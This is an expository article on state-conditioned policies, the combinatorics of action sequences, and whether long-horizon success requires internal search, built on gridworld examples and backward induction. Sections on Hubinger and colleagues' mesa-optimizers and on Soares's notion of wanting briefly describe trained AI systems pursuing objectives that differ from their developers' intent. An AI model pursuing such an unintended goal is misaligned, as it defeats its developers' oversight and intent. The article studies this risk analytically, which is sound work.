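# State-conditioned policies and the combinatorics of action sequences

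## Action sequences, states and policies

A state-conditioned policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action based only on its current situation, regardless of how the agent got there. The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything outside it. The idea comes from the theory of sequential decisions, in which one choice changes the circumstances of the next. A robot crossing a room, a chess player and a program that repairs other programs all make decisions of this kind. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by rewarding them for results, builds on this theory.

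The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of a task, so when a trained system succeeds at a long task, it has usually taken a sequence of actions that isn't in its training data. People disagree about what this success shows about the system's internal computation, particularly whether the system must compare possible actions before taking one.

### Counting sequences

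The horizon, H, is the number of actions an agent takes in one run of a task. If A actions are available at every step, there are A choices for the first action, A × A for the first two, and A^H for the whole run. With only two actions, ten steps give 1,024 sequences and thirty steps give more than a billion. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) use the same count, written K^N for K options at each of N decisions, to explain why neither a person nor a machine can plan by evaluating every possible course of action.

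A grid of 10 by 10 cells illustrates the numbers. The agent starts in the south-west corner, and its goal is in the north-east corner. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, and a move off the edge leaves it where it was. These movement rules come from a standard example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

On the 100-cell grid, the goal lies nine cells east and nine cells north of the start, so the crossing takes at least 18 moves. Four actions over 18 steps give 4^18 = 68,719,476,736 possible sequences. To arrive in 18 moves, the agent must go east exactly nine times and north exactly nine times, because a single step south or west, or a bump against the edge, leaves it short of the goal. The moves can come in any order, so the number of shortest paths is the number of ways to place nine east moves among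 18 positions, 18!/(9! × 9!) = 48,620. Roughly one sequence in 1.4 million reaches the goal.

These counts grow at very different rates as the grid gets larger:

| Grid | Moves (H) | Sequences (4^H) | Shortest paths | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 8 | 65,536 | 70 | 25 |
| 10 by 10 | 18 | about 69 billion | 48,620 | 100 |
| 20 by 20 | 38 | about 7.6 × 10^22 | about 35 billion | 400 |

Suppose the training data for the 10 by 10 grid contain 1,000 different shortest paths. That is about 2 percent of them, so an agent that picked evenly among all the shortest paths would take one from outside the data 98 times in 100. On the 20 by 20 grid a thousand paths would be about one in 35 million, and practically every successful run would be new. (An agent that always goes east first and then north repeats a single route for ever. For runs to be new, something has to vary: the starting point,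 the obstacles, chance events, or the agent's own choices.)

### Open-loop plans and closed-loop policies

An agent can cross the grid by following either an open-loop plan or a closed-loop policy. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, here a list of 18 moves, which the agent carries out regardless of what happens along the way. A closed-loop policy is a rule that chooses each action after observing the result of the earlier ones, such as "Go east until the last column, then go north."

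If every move works, the list and the rule both take the agent to the goal. But suppose the agent slips on its fourth move and stays where it was. The remaining 14 moves of the list then take it to a cell one short of the goal, and the list has no more moves. An agent following the rule goes east once more because it has not yet reached the last column, and it arrives one move late.

A reply in the comments on Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* attributes the difficulty of long open-loop plans in real environments to small errors in prediction or execution, which compound until almost nothing about the distant future can be predicted. Engineers who want their systems to plan therefore tend to use model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, takes an action, observes the result, and plans again. This method is closed-loop and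 involves a great deal of planning, so whether an agent responds to feedback is a separate matter from whether it plans.

### States, observations and histories

A state is a description of the situation that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Sutton and Barto express this with a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that the agent lands in state s′ and receives reward r after it takes action a in state s. Once s and a are known, earlier states and actions make no difference to what comes next. This is called the Markov property. On the grid, the agent's cell is enough to serve as the state, because an agent in the seventh column and fourth row faces the same probabilities whether it went east first or north first.

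Sutton and Barto stress that the Markov property restricts the state, not the process. If the past still matters once the state is known, the state description has left something out. Their recycling robot shows how little a state may need to contain. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go back to recharge. Over 100 decisions, the robot has at least 2^100 possible action sequences, a 31-digit number, but only two states.

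That works because, in the example, the chance that a search drains the battery depends only on whether the charge is high or low. If the chance rose with every search since the last recharge, "high" would cover situations with different risks of draining the battery, and the state would have to include the number of searches or a more precise measurement of the charge.

Warren Powell, who writes on decisions under uncertainty, points out on his page *State variables* that Sutton and Barto's textbook never explicitly defines a state. The book first describes it as whatever information is available about the environment, and later as everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. These descriptions can differ because an agent may lack information that matters, so it helps to have another word for the information it does have.

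An observation is what the agent perceives at one step, and it may leave out part of the state. For example, an agent on the 10 by 10 grid might have a sensor that detects only which edges of the grid are right beside it. The sensor has nine possible readings, one for each corner, one for each side, and one for the interior. All 64 interior cells produce the same reading, though their distances to the goal range from 2 to 16 moves. The agent might do better by using its history, which is all its observations and actions so far. If it remembers starting in the south-west corner and moving east three times, it can work out where it is. The history grows with every step, so agents often condense it, for instance into a belief state, which is the probability distribution over states given the history.

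Sutton and Barto define a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of selecting each action, written π(a|s). This is a state-conditioned policy, also known as a Markov policy. It is a special case of a closed-loop policy, which may also depend on the history. On the grid, a deterministic policy is a table with one arrow for each of the 99 cells other than the goal. There are 4^99, or about 4 × 10^59, possible tables, far more than there are 18-move sequences, but each table has only 99 entries.

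### Search and amortisation

The definition of a policy specifies its inputs and outputs, but not how the outputs are computed from the inputs. An agent could cross the grid by following a printed table with an arrow for each cell. It could also use a program that holds a map and, at each cell, generates candidate routes, measures them, and takes the first step of the shortest. If the program breaks ties in the right way, it chooses the same move as the table in every cell.

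The program searches. Internal search is the same kind of computation inside a trained model, which generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them, and selects among them. An agent using the table does not search, because somebody already compared the options, perhaps by working backwards from the goal, and recorded the outcome as arrows.

A learned counterpart of the table is an amortised policy, one whose optimisation took place in training, so that it outputs an action without comparing alternatives at run time. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the general form. Many applications have to solve one problem after another of the type

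y*(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x),

where x is the context, f is the objective (here a cost), and y*(x) is a choice of y that makes the cost as low as possible in that context. For a robot, x could be the angles and speeds of its joints, y the torques to apply, and f a measure of how badly those torques serve the task. A conventional solver tackles the problem from scratch at each x, trying and improving values of y. An amortised method trains a model to predict y*(x) directly from x. Amos calls the model fully amortised if it maps the context to a solution without accessing the objective f, and semi-amortised if it does access f, typically over several rounds, as when a model starts from a learned guess and improves it by a few steps of calculation. He counts many reinforcement-learning policies among the amortised solutions to control problems.

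Amortising computation means spreading it over many uses. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each later use takes little. Amos gives an example from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns compact codes for images. Its trained component solves a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

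Millidge calls the alternative direct optimisation, in which the system computes a good response to its current situation. His standard example is a chess program that builds a tree of possible continuations before each move. He argues that such a program needs no examples of play if it has the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised chess player would have to see millions of games. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between two systems in humans, who appear to use a mixture of them. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model-based system that simulates the consequences of possible actions, which is slow but can find good actions even in states the person has never met. The model-free system is fast but needs experience, because it relies on how actions turned out before in the same or similar states.

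Many artificial systems also mix the two, usually because their designers built a search procedure around a trained network. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a well-known example. We can tell that such a system searches by reading its code. It is harder to tell when nobody wrote a search into the network, because it may still have learned one in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the usual vocabulary for that case. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network's parameters, is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that score well on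 the training objective. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from Greek and was chosen as the opposite of "meta", because one optimizer sits below another. The network compares its options using its mesa-objective, which the programmers did not specify and which emerged because training favoured a network whose objective led to good scores.

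Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on how its inputs relate to its outputs or how good its results are. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed the cap did the searching. The table of arrows and the route-measuring program also differ in their internal algorithms, though an observer who watched only their moves could not tell them apart.

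The difference matters for AI safety because a mesa-optimizer's objective may not match the one its developers trained it on, so it could pursue the wrong goal just as skilfully in unfamiliar conditions. An amortised system may generalise badly to new cases, but Millidge expects its behaviour to stay closer to what it did before, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit.

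According to the novelty argument, a trained system that keeps producing long successful action sequences must be searching for them internally, because almost every such sequence is new. The state-conditioned reply is that the number of sequences is irrelevant, because a policy needs only the right action in each state.

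## The case that new long action sequences require search

The novelty argument starts from counts like those for the grid. It runs as follows:

1. A long task has far more successful action sequences than any training data could contain, so a system that keeps succeeding is nearly always producing sequences it never saw in training.
2. A stored response can only return what training put there, so it cannot supply a sequence the system never saw.
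3. The system must therefore work out its actions while it carries out the task.
4. The training sequences succeeded because they led to the goal, and the only way to find an action that leads to the goal in a new case is to compare what the available actions would lead to.
5. The system therefore searches internally.

Premise 1 is arithmetic, and it holds whenever something varies between runs. Premise 2 is true of a table that stores whole sequences. A table of 1,000 paths across the grid can return only those paths. Premise 2 is much less certain when the stored items are smaller than a whole sequence. For example, a typist who has learned where each key is can type a sentence nobody has typed before.

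Premise 4 goes beyond premise 3, because a system can compute an answer without comparing alternatives. A pocket calculator adds two numbers it has never received before by following a fixed procedure, without considering other answers. A defender can reply that addition has a known procedure, whereas nobody knows a rule that leads from the state of a failing company to the right next decision. If a task has no such rule, or none short enough to learn, comparing consequences may be the only method left. I think this is the best reading of the premise, but it depends on whether such a rule exists and is short enough to learn, which we can't infer from the number of possible sequences.

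Several published arguments resemble this one, though they count different things.

### Long horizons and descriptions of the goal

In *dxu's shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer dxu comes closest to arguing from the number of possible action sequences. In dxu's account, a system comes to represent a goal when the desired outcome is easier to describe than the paths that lead to it. As the horizon grows, the possible paths multiply and become more complicated, until the only workable way to pick out the good ones is by where they end. The system then needs a way to use a description of the outcome to choose actions, which is what dxu means by goal-oriented reasoning. By this reasoning, learned optimizers should appear exactly where simple rules about the path no longer work.

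Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, because a few short-sighted rules are enough for perfect play. dxu leaves open where rules of thumb stop being enough and search becomes necessary, and makes an exception for tasks where search would take too much computation. When computation is limited, dxu expects the best approach to complex tasks to combine rules of thumb for judging intermediate states with something like search for reaching them.

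The grid shows that the number of good paths doesn't determine how hard they are to describe. The short description "19 moves east and 19 moves north, in any order" covers all the billions of shortest paths across the 20 by 20 grid. If someone scatters walls across the grid, fewer of those paths survive, but the remaining ones take much longer to describe. "Reach the north-east corner" is as short as before. The irregularity of the good paths therefore supports dxu's argument more than their number does. Longer tasks often, but not necessarily, have more irregular solutions.

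### Training effort spread over many tasks

Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would favour a network that searches. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. On the 10 by 10 grid, about one 18-move sequence in 1.4 million reaches the goal, so narrowing all the sequences down to the successful ones takes about 20 bits.

They hypothesise that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can spend these bits on tuning the network's responses, or the network can spend them at run time on choosing its actions. Training has to prepare the network for every version of the task that might come up, whereas a search at run time only has to deal with the version at hand. Their model of this trade-off is

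x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of instances of the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the optimization power that training applies, in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network applies through its own search in each instance.
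- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a network capable of x bits of search.
- x* is the value of x that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

If training uses f(x) of its P bits to produce the search ability, P − f(x) bits remain for tuning responses, or (P − f(x))/N for each of the N instances. Search contributes its full x bits to every instance because it runs afresh each time. f(x) cannot exceed P, and the network's computing power also limits x.

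Suppose P = 1000 and each bit of search ability costs ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x and x is at most 100. The total optimization power per instance is then:

| Instances (N) | No search (x = 0) | Some search (x = 50) | Full search (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

With five instances, putting all of the training into tuned responses works best. With 50 instances, those responses get only 20 bits each, while putting all of the training into search gives 100 bits per instance. Search becomes the better choice above N = 10, because each additional bit of search takes 10 bits of training.

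The sudden switch from no search to full search comes from assuming that each bit of search ability requires the same resources. If later bits require more than earlier ones, as with f(x) = x²/10, the best choice at N = 10 is x = 50. That gives 125 bits per instance, compared with 100 for either no search or full search, so the network does best with a mixture of tuned responses and search.

N is the number of task instances that need distinct policies, not the number of action sequences. On the 10 by 10 grid with a fixed goal, a single table of arrows works from every starting cell, so N = 1 even though there are billions of sequences. With the linear cost above, tuned responses then get 1,000 bits and full search gives 100. A 20 by 20 grid has about a trillion times as many shortest-length sequences, and N is still 1. But a 5 by 5 grid whose walls change before every run can have a large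 N, even though a run may take only eight moves. The model therefore gives a reason to expect search in varied environments, but not merely because a task is long.

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution to illustrate the effect of variety. Evolution must spread its optimization across a huge range of circumstances, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, stay very simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimization themselves, using what they perceive at the time, and humans can find good policies in entirely new environments.

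The paper describes this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications and acknowledges that N is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. For a household robot, an instance might be a house, a room, or a particular arrangement of furniture. The advantage of search also depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. The more that training on one instance helps with others, the smaller this advantage becomes. For example, "Go east until the last column, then go north" works on open grids of every size, so learning it on one grid prepares the agent for all of them.

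Even where search would be best, training may fail to produce it. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes, so it needs a route to the search algorithm along which performance keeps improving, more or less. Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of such an algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. They conclude only that varied environments create a pull towards search, which is weaker than the "must" in the novelty argument. (They go further about chess, where they think a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well.)

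### Search as a short program

The second argument in Hubinger and colleagues is that training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a much shorter program than the complicated policy it replaces. The network stores a way to find the details of the policy instead of storing the details themselves.

One example is a system that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. The system could store every turn for that maze, but a long and complicated maze would require a long list. A general path-finding algorithm is fairly short, and its length doesn't depend on the maze. If training selects for short programs, it might therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one.

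Suppose every junction offers two ways forward, so that recording a turn takes one bit, and suppose the path-finding program takes 4,000 bits. The list of turns is shorter than the program for a path with 1,000 junctions, but longer for a path with 10,000. Task length therefore matters in its own right, as it should under the novelty argument, but its effect is much more gradual. Each extra junction doubles the number of possible sequences of turns but adds only one bit to the list, so the pressure to compress grows in proportion to H rather than exponentially.

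A short program also need not be a search. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall, a person can get from the entrance to the exit by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any routes. The path will usually include some dead ends, so this method would fail on a task that rewards only the shortest path. A preference for short programs favours search on tasks where simpler rules aren't good enough.

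Compression also requires structure. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would be unlikely to benefit from it. They expect a penalty on computing time to discourage search, because it would favor working out useful rules during training over having the network do that work when it runs.

### Plans too large to write down

Another argument concerns what a plan would have to contain to cover every possible turn of events. It appears in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that paraphrases a conversation with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer. The list is exponentially long and most of the plans don't work, so he thinks the hard part is finding a good one, whether an agent does this to act or a program does it to give advice.

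Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. His example is a biologist doing experiments. A full plan would be a decision tree that specifies the next experiment for every possible result of each one. If every experiment has ten possible results, a plan for ten experiments has ten billion branches, and the biologist will follow only one of them.

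Soares argues that even with unlimited memory, there wouldn't be enough time to prepare the tree. A scientist who gets a surprising result often has to rethink the concepts behind the experiment. Anyone writing a complete plan would have to do this rethinking in advance for every possible result. Soares writes that "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans". The instruction to do some science and digest the results replaces the whole tree, and the reasoner mostly has to digest only the results that occur.

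Soares says that even chess is too chaotic for a program to give a player all the moves at the start. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tried to find an opening that would make grandmaster Magnus Carlsen's replies as predictable as possible. Using statistics from recorded games, the commenter estimated that Carlsen would follow the best line they found for six moves about 20 percent of the time. Even if each reply could be predicted with 98 percent accuracy, an opponent would follow a 40-move line to the end only about 45 percent of the time.

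Soares made this argument in a discussion of oracles, AI systems that only answer questions or propose plans. He thinks that if a task is hard enough, an oracle will find no plan, run out of memory and time, propose running a reasoner as events unfold, or ask for observations along the way and return one action at a time. An oracle that returns one action at a time is following a closed-loop policy, so the argument against writing out the tree doesn't rule out an agent that asks what to do at each step. Soares's point is about safety, because people need to make sure that a reasoner or an oracle has the right goals if it has to keep choosing actions during the task.

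The argument also leaves open what kind of computation chooses the actions. Another commenter describes a table that pairs every series of observations with an action, and contrasts it with a plan that says to make an observation and then run a function on it. The function can be far smaller than the table, but it could be either a search or a fixed rule. Soares himself agreed that there are degrees of compression short of a full reasoner, and that chess plans might not need one.

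In a related claim from 2023, Soares said that a system wants an outcome, in a behavioural sense, if it keeps steering towards that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long tasks in a complicated world keep producing obstacles, so he regards being able to complete them as more or less the same thing as wanting in this sense. The outcome a system wants may still differ from the one its developers trained it to pursue.

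By this definition, wanting doesn't imply internal search. An agent that goes east until the last column and then north will get back on course after any slip. This is a very modest version of the behaviour Soares describes, and the agent does it without comparing any options. Soares finds it hard to imagine a skilled long-term planner that contains no fairly strong optimization, but he offers this mainly as an intuition. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought Soares overstated the connection between long-term planning and wanting. He argued that a system can be good at saying which action would bring about X, and can adjust its advice when obstacles arise, without wanting X.

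### New sequences, new situations and new contingencies

These arguments appeal to different kinds of novelty, and it helps to separate three versions.

The numbered premises above use the new-sequences version, in which the agent takes actions in an order that doesn't appear in its training data. Every state it encounters may still be familiar, as it is for the recycling robot with its two battery levels.

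The new-situations version concerns states the agent has never encountered. If someone rebuilds the grid's walls before each run, an arrow that used to point towards the goal may now point into a wall, and the agent can face this problem on its first move. The model in Hubinger and colleagues belongs with this version because a new instance can require a new policy. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg's 1989 objection to storing an action for every possible situation also belongs here, because it rests on the number of situations.

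Soares defends the new-contingencies version, in which too many things could happen during the task for a plan to list them all. Some contingencies, such as a slip on the grid, leave the agent in a familiar state, where its usual response is enough. Others, such as a laboratory result that contradicts the accepted theory, put it in a new situation, where it may have no suitable response ready.

New action sequences are the easiest kind of novelty to establish, because we only need to count the possible sequences, but they are the weakest evidence that a system searches. New situations are stronger evidence, though to establish them we have to decide how different a state must be from the training data to count as new. For example, a program-repair agent's run of 200 actions is almost certainly a new sequence. We can't infer from its length whether the agent had already learned what to do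 with similar code.

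## The reply that a policy needs only the current state

The state-conditioned reply goes back at least to 1953, when the mathematician Richard Bellman gave a lecture on problems that take many decisions in a row, such as running a production line or managing a university's investments. The usual method was to work out the result of every possible sequence of decisions and choose the best. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, traced the difficulty of this method to "a demand for too much information". People carrying out a long process need only a rule that gives the next decision for whatever state they are in, so they don't have to know their later decisions in advance.

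If that is right, the novelty argument rests on a false assumption that stored responses can't supply a new sequence. A table with arrows for each cell of the grid doesn't store any sequences. In most cells, a step east and a step north are equally good, so the table can hold both arrows and the agent can pick one at random. This agent can produce all 48,620 shortest paths across the 10 by 10 grid from 99 table entries, without comparing routes.

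### Working backwards from the goal

The table still has to be filled in, and Bellman showed how to do this without trying every sequence. His method rests on the principle of optimality: in an optimal policy, whatever the first state and decision are, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the resulting state.

*Dynamic programming and discrete-time optimal control* illustrates the principle with a car trip. The fastest route from Prague to Ostrava goes through Brno, so friends who start in Brno can use the rest of that route. If there were a faster way from Brno, the driver from Prague would take it too.

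The principle makes it possible to calculate backwards from the end of a task. Suppose the agent on the 10 by 10 grid has 18 moves and stays in the goal once it arrives. It scores 1 if it is in the goal at the end and 0 if it isn't. Let V_k(s) be the best score it can get from cell s with k moves left. With no moves left, V_0 is 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. For every larger k,

V_k(s) = max_a V_{k−1}(next(s, a)),

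where next(s, a) is the cell that action a leads to from s.

With one move left, the goal and its two neighbours have the value 1, because the agent can still reach the goal from them in time. With two moves left, six cells have the value 1. This region grows by one step per round until it includes the start in round 18. In each cell, the agent then chooses an action that leads to a cell with the highest value.

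Each round considers four actions in each of 100 cells, so the calculation takes 100 × 4 × 18 = 7,200 evaluations, compared with about 69 billion sequences. On the 20 by 20 grid it takes 400 × 4 × 38 = 60,800, compared with about 7.6 × 10^22 sequences. One more move multiplies the number of sequences by four but adds only one round to the calculation.

This procedure is backward induction. It also works when actions have uncertain results and when rewards arrive along the way. Using the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) from the definition of a state, the recursion becomes

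V_k(s) = max_a Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + V_{k−1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and rewards r. For each action, the agent averages the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, weighted by how likely each result is. It then takes the action with the highest average.

### Why the history adds nothing

A Markov decision process is a decision problem that has the Markov property. If it has finitely many states, actions and steps, and the agent always observes the state, then some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as any other rule, even one that uses the whole history. This theorem is a standard part of the theory Bellman set out in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*, and Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* devotes a section to it.

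The proof in Mansour's *Markovian Policy* (1999) works backwards from the last step, as the calculation does. At the last step, the best obtainable result depends only on the state. Suppose the same holds with k − 1 steps left. With k steps left, every term in the recursion then depends only on the current state and the action, so the maximum depends only on the state and k. An agent that always takes a maximising action therefore needs to know only the current state and the number of steps left.

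*Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives a more intuitive argument. Suppose an agent can arrive in the same state by two different histories, and it behaves differently after each. From that point on it faces the same probabilities and rewards either way. If one way of continuing has the better expected result, the agent can use it after both histories and lose nothing. Doing this for every state removes all dependence on the past. (The chapter makes the argument for tasks with no fixed end. If there is a deadline, the two histories must also leave the same amount of time.)

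Finiteness matters because otherwise there may be no best action. If an agent can name any number below 1 and receives that number as its reward, it can always do slightly better. *When is a deterministic optimal policy in MDPs attainable?* (2025), a post about a proposition in Puterman's book, points out that an optimal policy is commonly defined as one that attains the maximum, and that this definition does not work in such cases.

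When the horizon is finite, the right action can depend on how much time is left. *MDPs, Markov policies, dynamic programming, comparison principle, principle of irrelevant information* gives the example of a machine that wears out. Its condition is rated from 0 (new) to 5 (worst), and in each period it has a 20 percent chance of getting one point worse. Each period costs the owner twice the machine's rating, and replacing the machine costs another 10. With three periods left and the machine in the worst condition, replacing it now has an expected total cost of about 20, while waiting costs 30. In the last period, the owner should keep the machine, because a new one would never be used.

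A policy for the machine therefore needs a clock as well as the machine's condition. It can do without the clock if the task has no fixed end and each step of delay makes a reward count for a little less. The agent then faces the same prospects whenever it is in a given state. *Markov Decision Problems* credits the statistician David Blackwell with proving in 1965 that some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal in this case.

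### Policies can outnumber sequences

The grid has about 6 × 10^48 times as many tables of arrows as 18-move sequences, so the saving can't come from there being fewer policies than sequences. *Markov Decision Problems* states as a theorem that the number of deterministic policies without a clock is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. An agent that tried whole policies one by one would do far worse than one that tried sequences.

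The recycling robot has two actions at high charge and three at low charge, so it has only six policies, far fewer than its possible action sequences over 100 decisions. Whether a task has more policies or more sequences depends mostly on whether it has more states or more steps.

Backward induction is fast because it splits the problem into one decision per state for each number of moves left. Once it has the values of the neighbouring cells, it can choose the move from a cell without using the rest of the grid, and that choice applies to every sequence that passes through the cell. The cell five columns east and four rows north of the start, for example, lies on 126 × 126 = 15,876 of the shortest paths, because 126 shortest routes lead to it from the start and 126 lead from it to the goal. A method that evaluates complete sequences works out the consequences of leaving that cell thousands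 of times.

A combination lock shows the same effect. Ten dials with ten digits each have ten billion combinations. But if each dial clicks at its correct digit, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 100 tries. The values V_k(s) serve the same purpose as the clicks, because they make it possible to check one decision without checking all the others.

### What feedback adds

If the agent knows the grid and every move works as intended, feedback makes no difference. Someone could follow the policy's arrows from the starting cell, write down the moves, and give the agent an open-loop plan that does equally well from that cell. Bellman accepted both approaches for such problems. But when a decision determines only the probabilities of what happens next, he considered listing all the sequences "virtually impossible".

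Suppose each move on the grid has a 10 percent chance of failing, which leaves the agent where it was, and the agent has 24 moves. An open-loop plan of 12 moves east and 12 moves north gets it to the goal about 95 percent of the time. The rule "Go east until the last column, then go north" succeeds about 99.3 percent of the time, because an agent with good luck on the way east has more moves left for going north. The failure rate drops from about one run in 20 to one in 130. (The open-loop plan does this well only because the edges of the grid stop surplus moves from carrying the agent past the goal.)

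A written plan could match the rule by including instructions for every contingency. Each of the 24 moves can either work or fail, so there are 2^24 (nearly 17 million) patterns of success and failure. The rule covers them all with the same 99 arrows, because very different patterns can leave the agent in the same cell. This is the best answer to Soares's point that a complete plan would be an enormous decision tree. An agent with a policy doesn't need the tree where its branches lead back to the same states.

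Roboticists made similar arguments in the 1980s. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, wrote that a robot that follows a plan without checking whether its actions have the intended effects is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a kind of plan that contains no fixed course of action.

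Planning programs of the time usually took a starting situation and a desired final one, and returned a sequence of actions leading from the first to the second. Schoppers gave the planner only a goal condition. Without a starting situation, the planner couldn't plan for one particular course of events, so it had to specify a reaction for every anticipated situation. Schoppers called the result a universal plan and described it as a compact representation of every classical plan for the goal. The robot carries out different parts of the plan depending on what happens during execution.

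Schoppers's universal plans even provided for sabotage. Suppose a robot is stacking blocks and somebody knocks the tower over. If the robot were following a fixed sequence, it would go on to place the fourth block where the top of the tower had been. With a universal plan, it would detect that the first block is on the floor and use its reaction for that situation. It doesn't need a special repair plan, because the universal plan already covers that state.

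*On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to actions, which makes it a state-conditioned policy. In his dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) related such plans to the programs that control industrial processes. These systems show that a machine can produce new sequences of actions without generating them in advance. But a planner had to anticipate the situations and construct the reactions beforehand.

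### Asking for one action at a time

The reply also came up in the discussion of Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A commenter who knew his argument about the decision tree saw no reason why people couldn't ask a system, at each point in time, which action would maximise the expected value of some outcome X. To the commenter, asking repeatedly as events unfolded didn't seem very different from asking once.

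The commenter described a way to train a system to work like this. Suppose an AI has six months to complete a project. Every hour, a human reviews what it has done and rates how useful those actions seem for the long-term objective. The AI then learns to take actions that look good to the reviewer, and the commenter thought such an AI would be much less likely to want the final outcome for itself. The commenter considered it unclear whether a system trained this way would perform far worse on long projects, as some people would expect.

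One objection to this reply is that something still has to work out which action to take in each state. Another participant expected that even a vastly intelligent reasoner would lack the resources to compare all possible outcomes, and would have prepared one or a few plans before anyone asked. If so, the planning would still happen when someone asked for one action at a time, but most of the plan would be hidden from them.

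The recursion partly supports the rejoinder. The value V_{k−1}(s′) covers everything that can happen from the next state to the end of the task. The best action on the first day of a six-month project may therefore depend on what will be possible in the last week. A policy reduces the number of separate decisions an agent has to work out, but each decision still has to take the future into account.

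An agent can sometimes choose the best action without looking ahead, as in an example from Bellman's lecture. A mining machine can work in either of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. Each time it is used, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the mine's remaining gold or breaks down permanently. To extract the most gold on average before the machine breaks, the owner should divide the gold expected from the next use in each mine by the chance that this use breaks the machine, then choose the mine with the higher ratio.

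Suppose each mine holds 100 kilograms of gold. The machine has a 90 percent chance of surviving in Anaconda and extracting a fifth of the gold, so the expected yield is 18 kilograms and the ratio is 18/0.1 = 180. It has a 60 percent chance of surviving in Bonanza and extracting half, so the expected yield is 30 kilograms and the ratio is 30/0.4 = 75. Under the rule, the owner starts with Anaconda, even though the expected yield of the next use is higher in Bonanza. After four successful uses, Anaconda is down to about 41 kilograms and a ratio of 74, so the owner should move the machine to Bonanza.

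The rule accounts for the future because it includes the chance of breaking the machine, which would lose all the gold the machine could still extract. The mathematical analysis of future uses was done once, when the rule was derived, so anyone applying the rule needs only the amounts of gold left and some fixed numbers. An amortised policy could in principle work the same way, even if nobody could write down the rule it has learned.

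Bellman also warned against expecting such formulas everywhere. Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro had found a counterexample showing that the simple ratio rule does not hold for more complicated decision processes. So the disagreement is over the fourth premise of the novelty argument, that an agent in a new case has to compare where its actions lead. The premise is false for a task with a learnable rule like the one for the gold mines. Without such a rule, the agent may have to look ahead at every step, even if its policy takes only the current state as input.

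### What the reply depends on

By the theorem, a good state-conditioned policy exists for any finite, fully observed decision process. For the reply to explain how a trained system succeeds at a real task, four further conditions have to hold:

1. **The system can learn the policy from a feasible amount of experience.** Backward induction on the grid used a complete map, which most trained systems don't have. The number of states can also explode. A situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions of a system, the time needed to compute an optimal policy provably grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length.

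2. **The policy gives good actions in states that were not in the training data.** A table has no entry for a new state, so the system has to generalise from states it knows. (Policies that imitate an expert have the separate difficulty that small errors can accumulate and take them into unfamiliar states.)

3. **The agent can observe the state.** The theorem assumes this, and what looks like a state may not be one. If wind causes the slips on the grid and a gust lasts for several moves, a slip on the last move makes another slip more likely. The agent's cell is then no longer a complete state, and an agent that remembers the slip has an advantage.

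4. **The current state shows whatever later steps will require.** An agent that may run an expensive test only three times needs to know how many tests it has already run. If its state leaves this out, a test that looks sensible now may use up the one it needs at the end.

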